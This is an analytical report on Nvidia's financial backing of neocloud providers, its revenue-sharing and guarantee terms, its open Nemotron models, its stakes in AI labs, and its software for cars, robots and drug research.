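Adding the $7 billion in shares gives the figure in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* (October 2026). The headline is misleading because $105 billion of the total is for OpenAI, a model lab. Shares, rental promises and lease guarantees for neoclouds come to about $47 billion, or $67 billion if neoclouds also take over all the leases that Nvidia expects to pass on.

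The Ohio guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills for 4.25 gigawatts of computing, and it grows as the developer finishes each of nine phases, the first in fiscal 2029. It ends if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that leading labs need this help because they are growing faster than their credit, whereas most of the company's customers can secure land and power for themselves.

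### The revenue-sharing model

At the start of July 2026, Nvidia turned its support for neoclouds into a regular programme. The first partners included Sharon AI, which is installing up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which is building a campus for up to 170,000 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Nvidia refers companies that want this capacity to the two clouds.

Early descriptions differed on how the clouds pay. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* that the clouds give up a share of revenue instead of paying the full cost upfront. Sweezy (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* that Nvidia gets both the full price upfront and a share of revenue. Sweezy's version matches what Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026): "we get paid twice".

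Kress said that lenders typically want one long-term customer to commit to the whole facility, but neoclouds have many customers. Nvidia therefore makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the capacity, paying a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. Above that minimum, it takes a share of the cloud's revenue. An independent lender still provides the loan and judges the risk itself.

According to Nvidia's filing, the cloud can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone who pays more. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers use the machines, or as Nvidia uses them for its own research. The cloud thus has something like a put option, the right but not the duty to sell at an agreed price.

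### A boom and a slump

Suppose that a neocloud buys $200 million of hardware from Nvidia and borrows to pay for it and the building. Each year it owes its lender $60 million and spends $20 million on running the site. Nvidia guarantees that the site will take in at least $70 million a year and gets 25 percent of any revenue above that. These are invented terms, since Nvidia hasn't published its percentages. One year might turn out like this, in millions of dollars:

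| | Boom | As planned | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants pay | 150 | 110 | 30 |
| Nvidia pays the neocloud | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Nvidia receives | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Neocloud's result after its loan and running costs | +50 | +20 | −10 |
| Its result without Nvidia's deal | +70 | +30 | −50 |

In the slump, the site earns $50 million less than it needs. Nvidia covers $40 million of the shortfall and the neocloud covers $10 million, or the lender loses that amount if the neocloud can't pay. Without Nvidia, the lender might have received only $10 million of the $60 million due. In the boom, the neocloud keeps most of the gain, Nvidia gets $20 million, and the lender gets its usual $60 million. The neocloud gives up part of its profit in good years in exchange for insurance in bad ones, and the lender agrees to the loan because of that insurance.

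Nvidia also earns $150 million on the hardware sale, at a gross margin of 75 percent. Five years as planned would add $50 million, and five boom years would add $100 million. Two years of slump would cost it $80 million and still leave it ahead. Nearly four years of slump would cost it the whole $150 million.

Whether Nvidia makes or loses money on the guarantee depends heavily on the odds of a boom or a slump. If there is a 30 percent chance of a boom, a 50 percent chance of a planned year and a 20 percent chance of a slump, Nvidia can expect to gain $3 million a year. If the chances of a boom and a slump are swapped, it can expect to lose $3 million a year. An ordinary insurer could spread that risk over many unrelated customers, but a fall in demand for AI would hit most of Nvidia's neoclouds at the same time. It would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales too, so the payments would be largest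 when Nvidia was earning least.

Nvidia would get some use out of idle machines, because it already rents cloud capacity for research. But it has promised to pay for that rented capacity too, so moving the research to the idle machines wouldn't save the money.

The sums are still small for Nvidia. The largest annual amount in its $36 billion of rental promises is $8 billion, in fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. Nvidia's net profit was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so $8 billion is about 11 days of profit at that rate. A slump that halved Nvidia's sales would hurt it much more than the guarantees would.

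### Who may rent the machines

On 28 August 2026, two days after Kress described the programme to investors, Nvidia denied a Wall Street Journal report that it had paused some of the deals. Some partners were annoyed that Nvidia was trying to influence how they ran their businesses, and people inside Nvidia were worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia had also told some clouds that they could lease the GPUs only to customers it approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

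A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the programme was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The newspaper had claimed that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, not that it had dropped the programme, so both accounts could be true if Nvidia paused those deals to rewrite the terms. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not say whether Nvidia had asked to approve customers.

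Nvidia could have an ordinary commercial reason for holding a right to reject tenants. If a tenant stops paying, Nvidia may have to make up the difference, and a bank in that position would also want to know who the tenants were. But because Nvidia also sells chips, it could use the right to keep out a start-up that was helping customers move to AMD's accelerators, or to favour companies in which it owned shares. There is no public evidence that it did either. A narrower right to reject tenants with poor credit would have protected Nvidia's money without giving it that power.

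In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies from outside China. The rule applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

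Nvidia's motive for the limit is probably political. Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips abroad that they can't freely import, and the US government has been trying to stop them. Losing Chinese tenants reduces a cloud's revenue, and Nvidia's too if it takes a share. The limit is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia wants to favour its own business. It is better evidence of Nvidia's influence, because a rule that salespeople pass on by word of mouth matters only if customers are afraid to ignore it.

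### Tighter terms in November

The neoclouds were under financial pressure by then. In one week in October, shares in three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 to 20 percent, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent, according to Parekh. Firmus had tried and failed to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia was in talks to support it again. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reported this and Huang's claim that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts".

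Huang may have been right, because demand for computing does not guarantee access to financing. Kress said in August that neoclouds would end the year with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. A company with full data centres can still struggle to borrow if investors doubt that rents will stay high for the life of the loan.

In November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were all under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This was mostly a clarification, since Nvidia's August filing already tied each guarantee to the start of a lease and the completion of a phase.

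Tunguz argues that Nvidia was also tightening its terms for neoclouds, and that this would make the company more dependent on the hyperscalers that are building competing chips. He points to the small fall in other customers' share of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. But sales to those customers grew by 18 percent in three months, and their share fell because sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by 23 percent. Clouds also arrange financing long before the hardware arrives, so terms that Nvidia changed in the autumn could hardly have affected deliveries in the same quarter. Tunguz may be right about the policy's eventual effect, but these figures are too early to show it.

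Nvidia's commitments show a hint of tightening. By 25 October the ceiling on its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, though it had not paid anything under them (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion, or about $540 billion with support for customers. If the difference of about $150 billion counts the guarantees at their ceiling, only about $32 billion remains for rental promises and leases that Nvidia expects to pass on, compared with $56 billion in July. Nvidia may have signed fewer deals, or it may have passed on some leases and other tenants may have taken capacity it had promised to rent.

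### Would these clouds exist without Nvidia?

Huang told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. He made weaker claims about two other neoclouds, saying that Nscale wouldn't be "where they are today" and Nebius wouldn't be "what they are today". The weaker claim is easier to believe, even for CoreWeave, which started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and was already renting out GPUs when Nvidia first invested in 2023. Lambda, another neocloud, dates from 2012, and Nebius came out of the break-up of the Russian internet company Yandex with billions of dollars in cash.

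Nvidia's decision to sell scarce GPUs to the neoclouds probably mattered more than its investments in them did. In 2023 the hyperscalers would have bought nearly everything Nvidia could make, which would have left the neoclouds with almost nothing to rent out. In that sense Huang is right that Nvidia made the neoclouds possible, though any supplier could say the same of the customers it chose to supply during a shortage.

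The guarantees are a better test of whether Nvidia does only what is needed. Private lenders didn't need Nvidia's backing to finance CoreWeave when Microsoft was the tenant, but they were more reluctant to finance sites for many small tenants. Huang told CNBC that neoclouds had trouble raising capital (EconoTimes, *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing*, 2026). Nvidia's guarantee may well decide whether a lender approves a site with many small tenants.

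The lenders may have had good reason to refuse, though. If they thought a site was too likely to lose money, a guarantee would only shift the loss to Nvidia without improving the project. Nvidia's help is useful if it can judge the risk better than a bank can, and it probably can judge one important part better, the future rent on today's GPUs. That rent depends on how good the next GPU is, how many Nvidia makes and when it sells them, and Nvidia knows its own plans.

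Nvidia also has some control over that risk. A neocloud may hesitate to buy chips if it fears that Nvidia will later flood the market, which is Rey and Tirole's commitment problem. A revenue guarantee from Nvidia reduces that fear, because Nvidia would have to pay for part of the damage and so has a reason to limit supply. A bank lending the same money couldn't offer that reassurance.

Huang presented the help as temporary, saying that neoclouds might need some investment "to get it off the ground" and would then grow on their own. So far, neither CoreWeave nor Firmus has followed that pattern. CoreWeave has had Nvidia's money since 2023, yet its bonds were yielding more than 15 percent by October 2026. Firmus needed more support within four months of joining the new programme. However, these are only two companies, during a sharp fall in the market.

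### Does Nvidia want to be a financier?

When Patel asked Huang about running a cloud, Huang said that Nvidia did not want to be in the financing business and would rather work with companies that were. Nvidia's August 2026 plan fits this preference. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would set up what Nvidia calls "independent financing platforms" to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Huang told CNBC that third parties would provide all of the money, and the borrowers would use their computing equipment as collateral, according to Fortune (2026).

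Kress likewise told investors, "We're not making loans." That is correct, but a guarantee exposes Nvidia to much the same risk as a loan, because Nvidia loses money if the borrower doesn't pay. Unlike a lender, a guarantor doesn't hand over cash at the start, so guarantees let Nvidia take on much more risk with the same amount of cash.

Nvidia also invests directly. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares and other equity, more than three times the $13.4 billion it spent on research and development. Much of the equity money went to model labs instead of clouds. Nvidia was acting as a financier on a very large scale, though it may not want to be one. It introduced the revenue-sharing programme less than three months after Patel published the interview.

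### The charge of circular finance

Critics call an arrangement circular when a supplier gives customers money that they use to buy its products, which makes its sales look stronger than the demand behind them. Kress acknowledged this criticism on the August call, mainly about Nvidia's support for model labs, and replied that the labs had proven technology and fast-growing demand.

Lucent, AT&T's former equipment division, set a well-known precedent in the late 1990s when it financed new phone companies' purchases of its products. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in such financing, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. Many of the new companies failed when investment in telecoms collapsed, and Lucent lost customers as well as the money it had lent them.

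At its October rate of sales, Nvidia takes in about $463 billion a year. Its rental promises, lease guarantees and leases to be passed on came to $59.5 billion in July, or 13 percent of those annual sales. Including the Ohio guarantee raises the share to 36 percent, which is more than Lucent had promised relative to its size. But Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, and it has more time because the Ohio guarantee builds up over years. A failure on Lucent's scale would cost Nvidia several months of profit without threatening its survival, but the neoclouds and their lenders have less protection.

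The shortage of GPUs is the best argument against the charge, at least for now. Kress said that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of sales in fiscal 2028, but that Nvidia could supply enough for growth of only about 70 percent. If that is right, a GPU that Nvidia helps a neocloud buy would otherwise have gone to another customer, so the financing hardly affects how many chips Nvidia sells.

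However, the same argument weakens Huang's claim that the financing is needed. If other customers would have bought the GPUs, the world would have had about as much computing without the financing. It would then mainly benefit Nvidia, by making the company less dependent on hyperscalers.

The shortage may also end before the rental promises do. Kress expected it to continue at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Only $6 billion of the $36 billion in promises falls due by then. The rest falls due later, when supply may have caught up and rents may have fallen.

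Neoclouds' income also depends on where their tenants get their money. Some neoclouds rent to hyperscalers, which can pay from their profits, while others rent to start-ups that depend on investors' money. Kress said that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that about 70 percent of such funding goes on computing. If investors lose confidence, the start-ups' rent will stop even if people like their products. The chips also serve as the lenders' collateral, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that many people fear the chips are losing value so fast that financing them will take ever more capital.

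Slower payment by Nvidia's customers is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks. Tunguz (2026) noted in August that customers were taking 60 days to pay on average, up from 45, and concluded that Nvidia was extending credit to the buyers making up for slower growth at the hyperscalers. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for large purchases by certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Few neoclouds have such a rating, so if Kress is right, the delay came mostly from companies that could easily have paid sooner.

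### Control without ownership

"We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress said in August, and called Nvidia "a neutral partner" to every neocloud. The first statement is accurate, but each of Nvidia's reported contract conditions covers something a cloud's owner would normally decide: which tenants to accept, how many of them may be Chinese, and, in Ohio, which hardware to install. Nvidia has disclosed the hardware condition only for the Ohio site. If it extended that condition to neoclouds, they could no longer offer tenants AMD's accelerators alongside Nvidia's.

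Neoclouds have some power to resist Nvidia. They can raise money elsewhere, though it may cost more, and under the terms in Nvidia's filing they can take their capacity back from Nvidia when someone offers a higher rent. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, their complaints also helped make Nvidia pause some deals, which an Nvidia subsidiary could not have done.

The revenue share makes it harder for Nvidia to stay neutral. In the example, Nvidia earns $150 million on $200 million of hardware no matter who buys it. If the buyer is a neocloud in the programme and business goes as planned, Nvidia earns another $50 million over five years. During a shortage, Nvidia therefore has a reason to supply that neocloud before a cloud that pays only for the hardware. Running its own cloud would give Nvidia a stronger incentive of the same kind, because it would keep all of the cloud's profit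 instead of a share of the revenue.

The incentive is still small. Kress expects revenue sharing to bring in "billions" over the medium to long term, while Nvidia sells more than $100 billion of data-centre products every quarter. Amazon alone is adding 2 million GPUs by the middle of 2028, many times the number that Sharon AI and Firmus together plan to install. Nvidia would lose more by delaying Amazon's order than it would gain from a share of a neocloud's rent. A small cloud outside the programme has less protection, because Nvidia could put it behind Firmus in the queue without risking much business.

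## Nvidia's own AI models, stakes in model labs and industry applications

Nvidia has no public cloud, but it trains AI models and gives them away. Its main family, Nemotron, does many of the same jobs as models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies use Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia owns shares in both. Nvidia also supplies software for cars, robots and drug research to customers including Mercedes-Benz and Lilly.

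### What Nvidia releases

Nemotron models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Many developers of open-weight models publish little else. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia promised to also release more than 10 trillion tokens of training data and its training recipes, so that other developers could repeat or adapt much of the work.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, is the largest model so far. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens and released several versions, including one from before the final stages of training, which suits developers who want to do those themselves. Nvidia has since released a 3.5 generation. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists two of its models: Super VL, which handles images as well as text, and the smaller Bolt.

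| Model | Total parameters (bn) | Parameters used per token (bn) | Memory for the parameters at four bits each (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | 275 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 | 9 | 37 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 | 3 | 15 |

Ultra therefore needs at least two of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, while Lightning fits on a good desktop computer. Lightning and Bolt are both licensed under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models that, unlike CUDA's licence, doesn't tie users to Nvidia's hardware. Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* repackages Bolt for llama.cpp, a program that also runs on Apple's and AMD's chips.

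### Speed and scores

Nvidia designed Ultra mainly for speed. Attention slows down on long text because the model has to read stored data about every earlier token. Ultra replaces many of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia compares its model of that name with three Chinese open-weight models on GB200 GPUs. Ultra produced text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, with about the same accuracy. The test used answers of 64,000 tokens, which suits Ultra because designs with Mamba layers do best on long texts. Nvidia ran Ultra with TensorRT-LLM and the other models with vLLM, so part of the difference in speed may come from the software.

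To improve Ultra's reasoning, Nvidia's engineers trained a specialist version, then taught the general model to imitate it along with other specialists. The reasoning specialist came close to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and beat it in mathematics:

| Test (percent correct) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ultra before this training | Ultra's reasoning specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 89.1 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
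| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 89.8 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 88.0 | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 34.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 |

Nvidia didn't release the specialist as a product, so its scores only suggest what the finished model can do. More than 80 percent of the specialist's training text consisted of science and mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model it was competing with. Nvidia also used Chinese Qwen models to prepare much of its legal data. Nemotron's quality therefore depends partly on other companies continuing to publish good models.

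An August report by The Information ranked Ultra among the best American open-weight models but below the best Chinese ones, according to the Korean journalist Park (2026) in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*.

There is less evidence about how Nemotron compares with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Lila Sciences, a biotech company, trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further and reached 61 percent accuracy in designing recipes for quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) reports that this was better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run. But the comparison covered only one task, which Lila had trained its model to do. The result suggests that a company with good data of its own can beat a stronger general model in its field, not that Nemotron is as capable as Astra.

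### Is Nvidia building a frontier model?

Bordoloi wrote in *Coopetition* (September 2026) that Nvidia was spending billions on frontier models and competing directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but he gives no source. The best-sourced reporting is a month older and describes a smaller ambition. People working on Nemotron 4 told The Information that the goal was to challenge the top open-source models, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Park adds that Nvidia wasn't trying to surpass the best closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

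Nvidia's later announcements fit the August report better than the September column. On 1 December, Nvidia said that the first model in the new family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 and generate tokens five times as fast. *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a larger version, Ultra, and a smaller one, Lightning, will follow. In August, the largest model was expected to have about a trillion parameters and to appear in late autumn at the earliest, but its final training hadn't begun.

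Nvidia's spending on Nemotron is also easy to overestimate. The roughly $27 billion Park mentions was the total of all Nvidia's multi-year cloud agreements in January 2026, not a budget for Nemotron.

A rough calculation puts the computing cost of Ultra's main training run at about $9 million, which Nvidia takes in every ten minutes. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a GB200 performs about 1,050 trillion operations per second, as in Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V3, that takes about 1.75 million GPU-hours, at an assumed $5 an hour. The true cost of Ultra was much higher, because this estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments, data preparation and the later stages of training. But even a hundred times as much would be less than $1 billion. Nvidia can easily afford to give models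 like this away, but the effect on its customers is harder to judge.

### Nemotron as a way to sell chips

Free models can make Nvidia's chips more valuable, just as cheap electricity does. Park describes the project as a way to win customers beyond the few largest buyers. A company that could never train its own model can adapt a free one, which it then needs hardware to run.

Research institutions have the clearest use for such models. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Argonne in the United States, Jülich in Germany and RIKEN in Japan are building research agents on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It regards the model's free release as a way to bring computing work to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's open releases also benefit other developers. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another company's model, cites Nvidia's open datasets and two of its training libraries. A developer that uses those libraries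 has another reason to train on Nvidia's GPUs.

Training its own models also helps Nvidia design chips, because it can learn from experiments whose results customers may not share. Ultra did most of its training arithmetic in NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. To measure the loss of accuracy, Nvidia's engineers switched a copy of the model to a 16-bit format at three points in the training and continued for 74 billion tokens. The four-bit model's error was less than 0.4 percent higher on average. When training became unstable at one point, switching to 16 bits didn't help, so the number format probably wasn't the cause.

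Nemotron also supports one of Huang's arguments against Google's TPUs. He told Patel that researchers need a chip they can program freely if they want to invent new kinds of model, including hybrids with Mamba-type layers, and Nvidia now has a large hybrid model of its own as an example.

However, Nvidia would get these benefits for chip design from training Nemotron even if it didn't publish the model. The case for giving it away depends on whether free models increase chip sales.

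### When a free model reduces chip sales

Free models aren't automatically good for Nvidia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays a lab $10 for a million tokens, and the lab spends $4 of that on computing with Nvidia's chips. The company then switches to a Nemotron model that needs only $1 of computing for the same job. If the company uses the same number of tokens, spending on Nvidia's hardware falls by three-quarters. It rises only if the company uses more than four times as many. The lab also loses the other $6, some of which it would have spent on chips for research.

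The result is different if the lab runs on Google's TPUs. Nvidia earned nothing from that company before the switch and now gets its $1 of computing. The effect on Nvidia's sales therefore depends on which lab loses the customer:

| The customer leaves | Chips the lab uses | Sales of Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia's | Fall, unless the customer uses much more AI |
| Anthropic | Google's, Amazon's and some of Nvidia's | Could rise or fall |
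| Google | Its own TPUs | Rise |
| Mistral or Reflection AI | Nvidia's | Change little |

Nvidia has more reason to avoid harming OpenAI than any other customer. Huang wrote in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost more than $3 billion.

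OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models also face the least competition from Nemotron, because customers who pay for the most capable model usually have work that a cheaper one can't do reliably. Their cheaper models are more exposed, because they handle simple, repetitive jobs, such as sorting documents, that a small free model may do well enough. Nvidia is interested in that work, and says its new Nemotron 3.5 Decision model will make quick choices for AI agents and reduce the computing they need.

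Mistral, a French lab, and Reflection AI, an American start-up, have more to lose because they also publish open-weight models and must earn money from them. Nvidia can give away a comparable model and recover the cost from hardware sales. Mistral sells largely to European companies and governments that want to control their own AI. In October, Briski promised Europeans nearly the same thing, with models that they could adapt to local data and run on infrastructure they control.

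Yet in March 2026 both labs joined the Nemotron Coalition, whose members work with Nvidia on training data, model design and evaluation. Other members include Thinking Machines Lab and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor has a clear reason to take part, since it pays for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. Thinking Machines sells a service for customising open-weight models, so it benefits from having a better free model to customise. Mistral and Reflection can use the shared data in their own models, but they are also improving a free competitor. They may have decided that Nvidia would build it anyway.

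Judging by its known users, Nemotron doesn't seem to have taken much business from the closed labs yet. National laboratories often can't send their data to an outside service, and many biotech companies would rather not. Without Nemotron, some of them would probably use a Chinese open-weight model instead. But this evidence comes mostly from customers Nvidia chose to publicise, and it doesn't show how much they use the models or what they used before.

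Nvidia is also advertising more directly against closed models. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that Nvidia urged companies to "own your own intelligence" when it presented its newest models in Washington in December. The alternative is to pay a lab such as OpenAI for access to a model, so Nvidia is urging OpenAI's potential customers to buy hardware instead, even though it relies on OpenAI's own hardware purchases.

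### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Nvidia has committed far more money to other companies' models than a Nemotron model is likely to cost. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's systems. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, replacing a September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's hardware.

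Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic partly makes up for the early chance that Huang admits he missed. But Anthropic was already running Claude on TPUs and Amazon's accelerators, and it did not give them up after the investment. Nvidia can at best gain a larger share of orders by investing in a lab that can use several kinds of chip.

Huang told Patel that Nvidia tries not to pick winners and would rather support all the important labs. One reason he gave was that Nvidia's own first graphics chip had the wrong design, so an investor would probably have expected the company to fail. Nvidia has also invested in Mistral, Thinking Machines and Elon Musk's xAI.

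Spreading money across competing labs makes good sense for a chip supplier, because Nvidia profits from the growth of AI whichever lab leads. It also reassures each lab that Nvidia has no single favourite. But three times as much money for OpenAI as for Anthropic could affect which lab grows faster, and a lab that gets nothing has to compete with rivals that Nvidia has helped finance.

Nvidia's stakes in the labs do little to discourage it from competing with them. OpenAI was valued at more than $800 billion after the investment, so $30 billion bought less than 4 percent of the company. If Nemotron cost OpenAI $1 billion in profit, Nvidia would lose less than $40 million as a shareholder. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site matters much more and, together with the chip sales, gives Nvidia a strong reason to keep OpenAI financially healthy.

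### The talks with Reflection AI

Buying a lab would be much harder to reconcile with not picking winners. The Financial Times reported on 10 October 2026 that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection AI or invest more in it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2024. Five days before the report, it released its first model, Beam, which specialises in coding and agent tasks.

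*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) lists the reported options. Nvidia could buy Reflection AI outright, or hire its staff and license its technology, which might avoid a long regulatory review. It could also add to the $800 million it has already invested, or supply more chips. Bloomberg's source described only a larger investment or an offer of computing power.

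The Financial Times said the two sides could agree within weeks, but no deal had been reported by the end of November. On 30 November, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage. The article relies on the Financial Times and Bloomberg, so it may only describe where the talks stood in October.

Supplying Reflection with more chips or taking a larger stake in it would fit Huang's policy, since Nvidia could offer the same to Mistral. Acquiring Reflection would change Nvidia's relationship with the other labs in the Nemotron Coalition. Mistral would be sharing data and model designs with the owner of a direct competitor, and would have to consider whether Reflection would get new GPUs first. It might then spend less on research, like the independent lab in Farrell and Katz's example.

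It is also hard to argue that Nvidia needs to own Reflection. The start-up has released a model and has computing contracts with SpaceX and Nebius. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, reported that the July contract with Nebius was for Nvidia's newest chips. If Reflection is running out of money, Nvidia could invest more without taking control. If Nvidia mainly wants a strong American open-weight model, it is already developing Nemotron 4.

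Nvidia may also have a political motive. The Trump administration hopes that Reflection will rival cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek, and Nvidia needs the US government's permission to export its chips. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. If it also bought Reflection, it would own two model developers and the site where their competitors publish models.

### How far Nvidia goes in driving

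At Nvidia's conference in March 2026, Huang called the company "vertically integrated but horizontally open". In the transcript (Nvidia, 2026), he argues that Nvidia has to understand each industry's problems because algorithms must be rewritten for GPUs. Nvidia then offers the resulting software to every company in that industry. The need to rewrite algorithms is a good reason to write libraries for carmakers, but a weaker reason to write the software that drives the car, which Nvidia also does.

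Nvidia's driving system uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide where the car should go, and it controls the steering and brakes. Mercedes-Benz uses it in the CLA, where the driver still has to supervise. Nvidia also publishes the Alpamayo models for companies that want to build their own system. These models decide how to handle a traffic situation and can explain the decision in words. The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is also meant for farm machines, mining vehicles and mobile robots.

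Nvidia sells carmakers the computer inside the car and the data-centre GPUs on which they train and test their software. Mercedes, which chose Nvidia in 2020, also agreed to share revenue from driving software in exchange for a lower initial chip price. Jaguar Land Rover made a similar agreement. These agreements resemble Nvidia's deals with neoclouds, because Nvidia takes part of its profit from what customers sell later.

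In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's automotive business had revenue of $592 million, about 1 percent of the company's total. This figure excludes the data-centre GPUs that carmakers buy, which may well be worth more. Nvidia can afford to offer Alpamayo for free if it leads to enough of those purchases.

Carmakers mostly treat Nvidia as a supplier, and some would like to replace it. Tesla designs its own driving chips. The Chinese carmakers Nio and Xpeng and the American company Rivian used Nvidia's chips before developing their own. They switched mainly to reduce costs and fit the chip to their software. Fear that Nvidia might enter their market can't have been the main reason, because Nvidia has shown no sign of wanting to make cars.

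Companies that sell driving software have more reason to see Nvidia as a rival. Wayve, a British start-up, offers carmakers a driving system that can run on Nvidia's in-car computer, and Nvidia offers them its own system for the same computer. Nvidia also owns shares in Wayve, so it is Wayve's supplier, investor and competitor. Carmakers benefit from this competition because they can buy Nvidia's computer and still choose Wayve's software.

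### Robots and drug discovery

Nvidia does not make robots, but it supplies computers, software and AI models to the developers who do. Its Jetson computers go inside the robot, and its simulation software lets developers test a robot before they build it. Its Cosmos models generate realistic video of the physical world, which developers use as training data. GR00T 2, an open model that Nvidia presented in December, builds on Cosmos and learns manual skills from human demonstrations. Nvidia says GR00T 2 can transfer those skills between robots with different bodies.

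A small robot maker without an AI team can start with GR00T and concentrate on motors and hands. Nvidia gets paid when that company buys a Jetson for each robot and rents GPUs to adapt the model. Larger robot makers often want to own the software because it determines what their products can do. Figure, an American humanoid robot maker backed by Nvidia, developed its own model, Helix, and Tesla writes the software for its Optimus robot. Both can train on Nvidia's hardware without using GR00T.

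GR00T is a bigger threat to Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, two start-ups that develop general-purpose models for other companies' robots. Nvidia has also invested in Skild. If GR00T becomes good enough for most factory work, robot makers will pay these start-ups only for what their models do better, as in Farrell and Katz's investment squeeze. That hasn't happened on any visible scale, and no company yet has a model that can do most household or factory jobs reliably.

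Nvidia's role in medicine is more limited. Its BioNeMo collection provides models and tools for predicting how proteins and other molecules behave. One of the models, CodonFM 5B, works with codons, the three-letter groups in which genes are written. The same protein can be written with many different codons, and the choice affects how much of the protein a cell makes. Therna Biosciences uses the model to design new treatments.

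Lilly is a hardware customer and research partner of Nvidia. It bought a supercomputer with more than 1,000 Blackwell GPUs, and in January 2026 the two companies said they would spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint laboratory. Lilly also uses Nvidia's open biology models, according to a summary of Lex Fridman's March 2026 interview with Huang. Nvidia makes money by selling computers and software support, while Lilly tests the drugs in patients and sells them.

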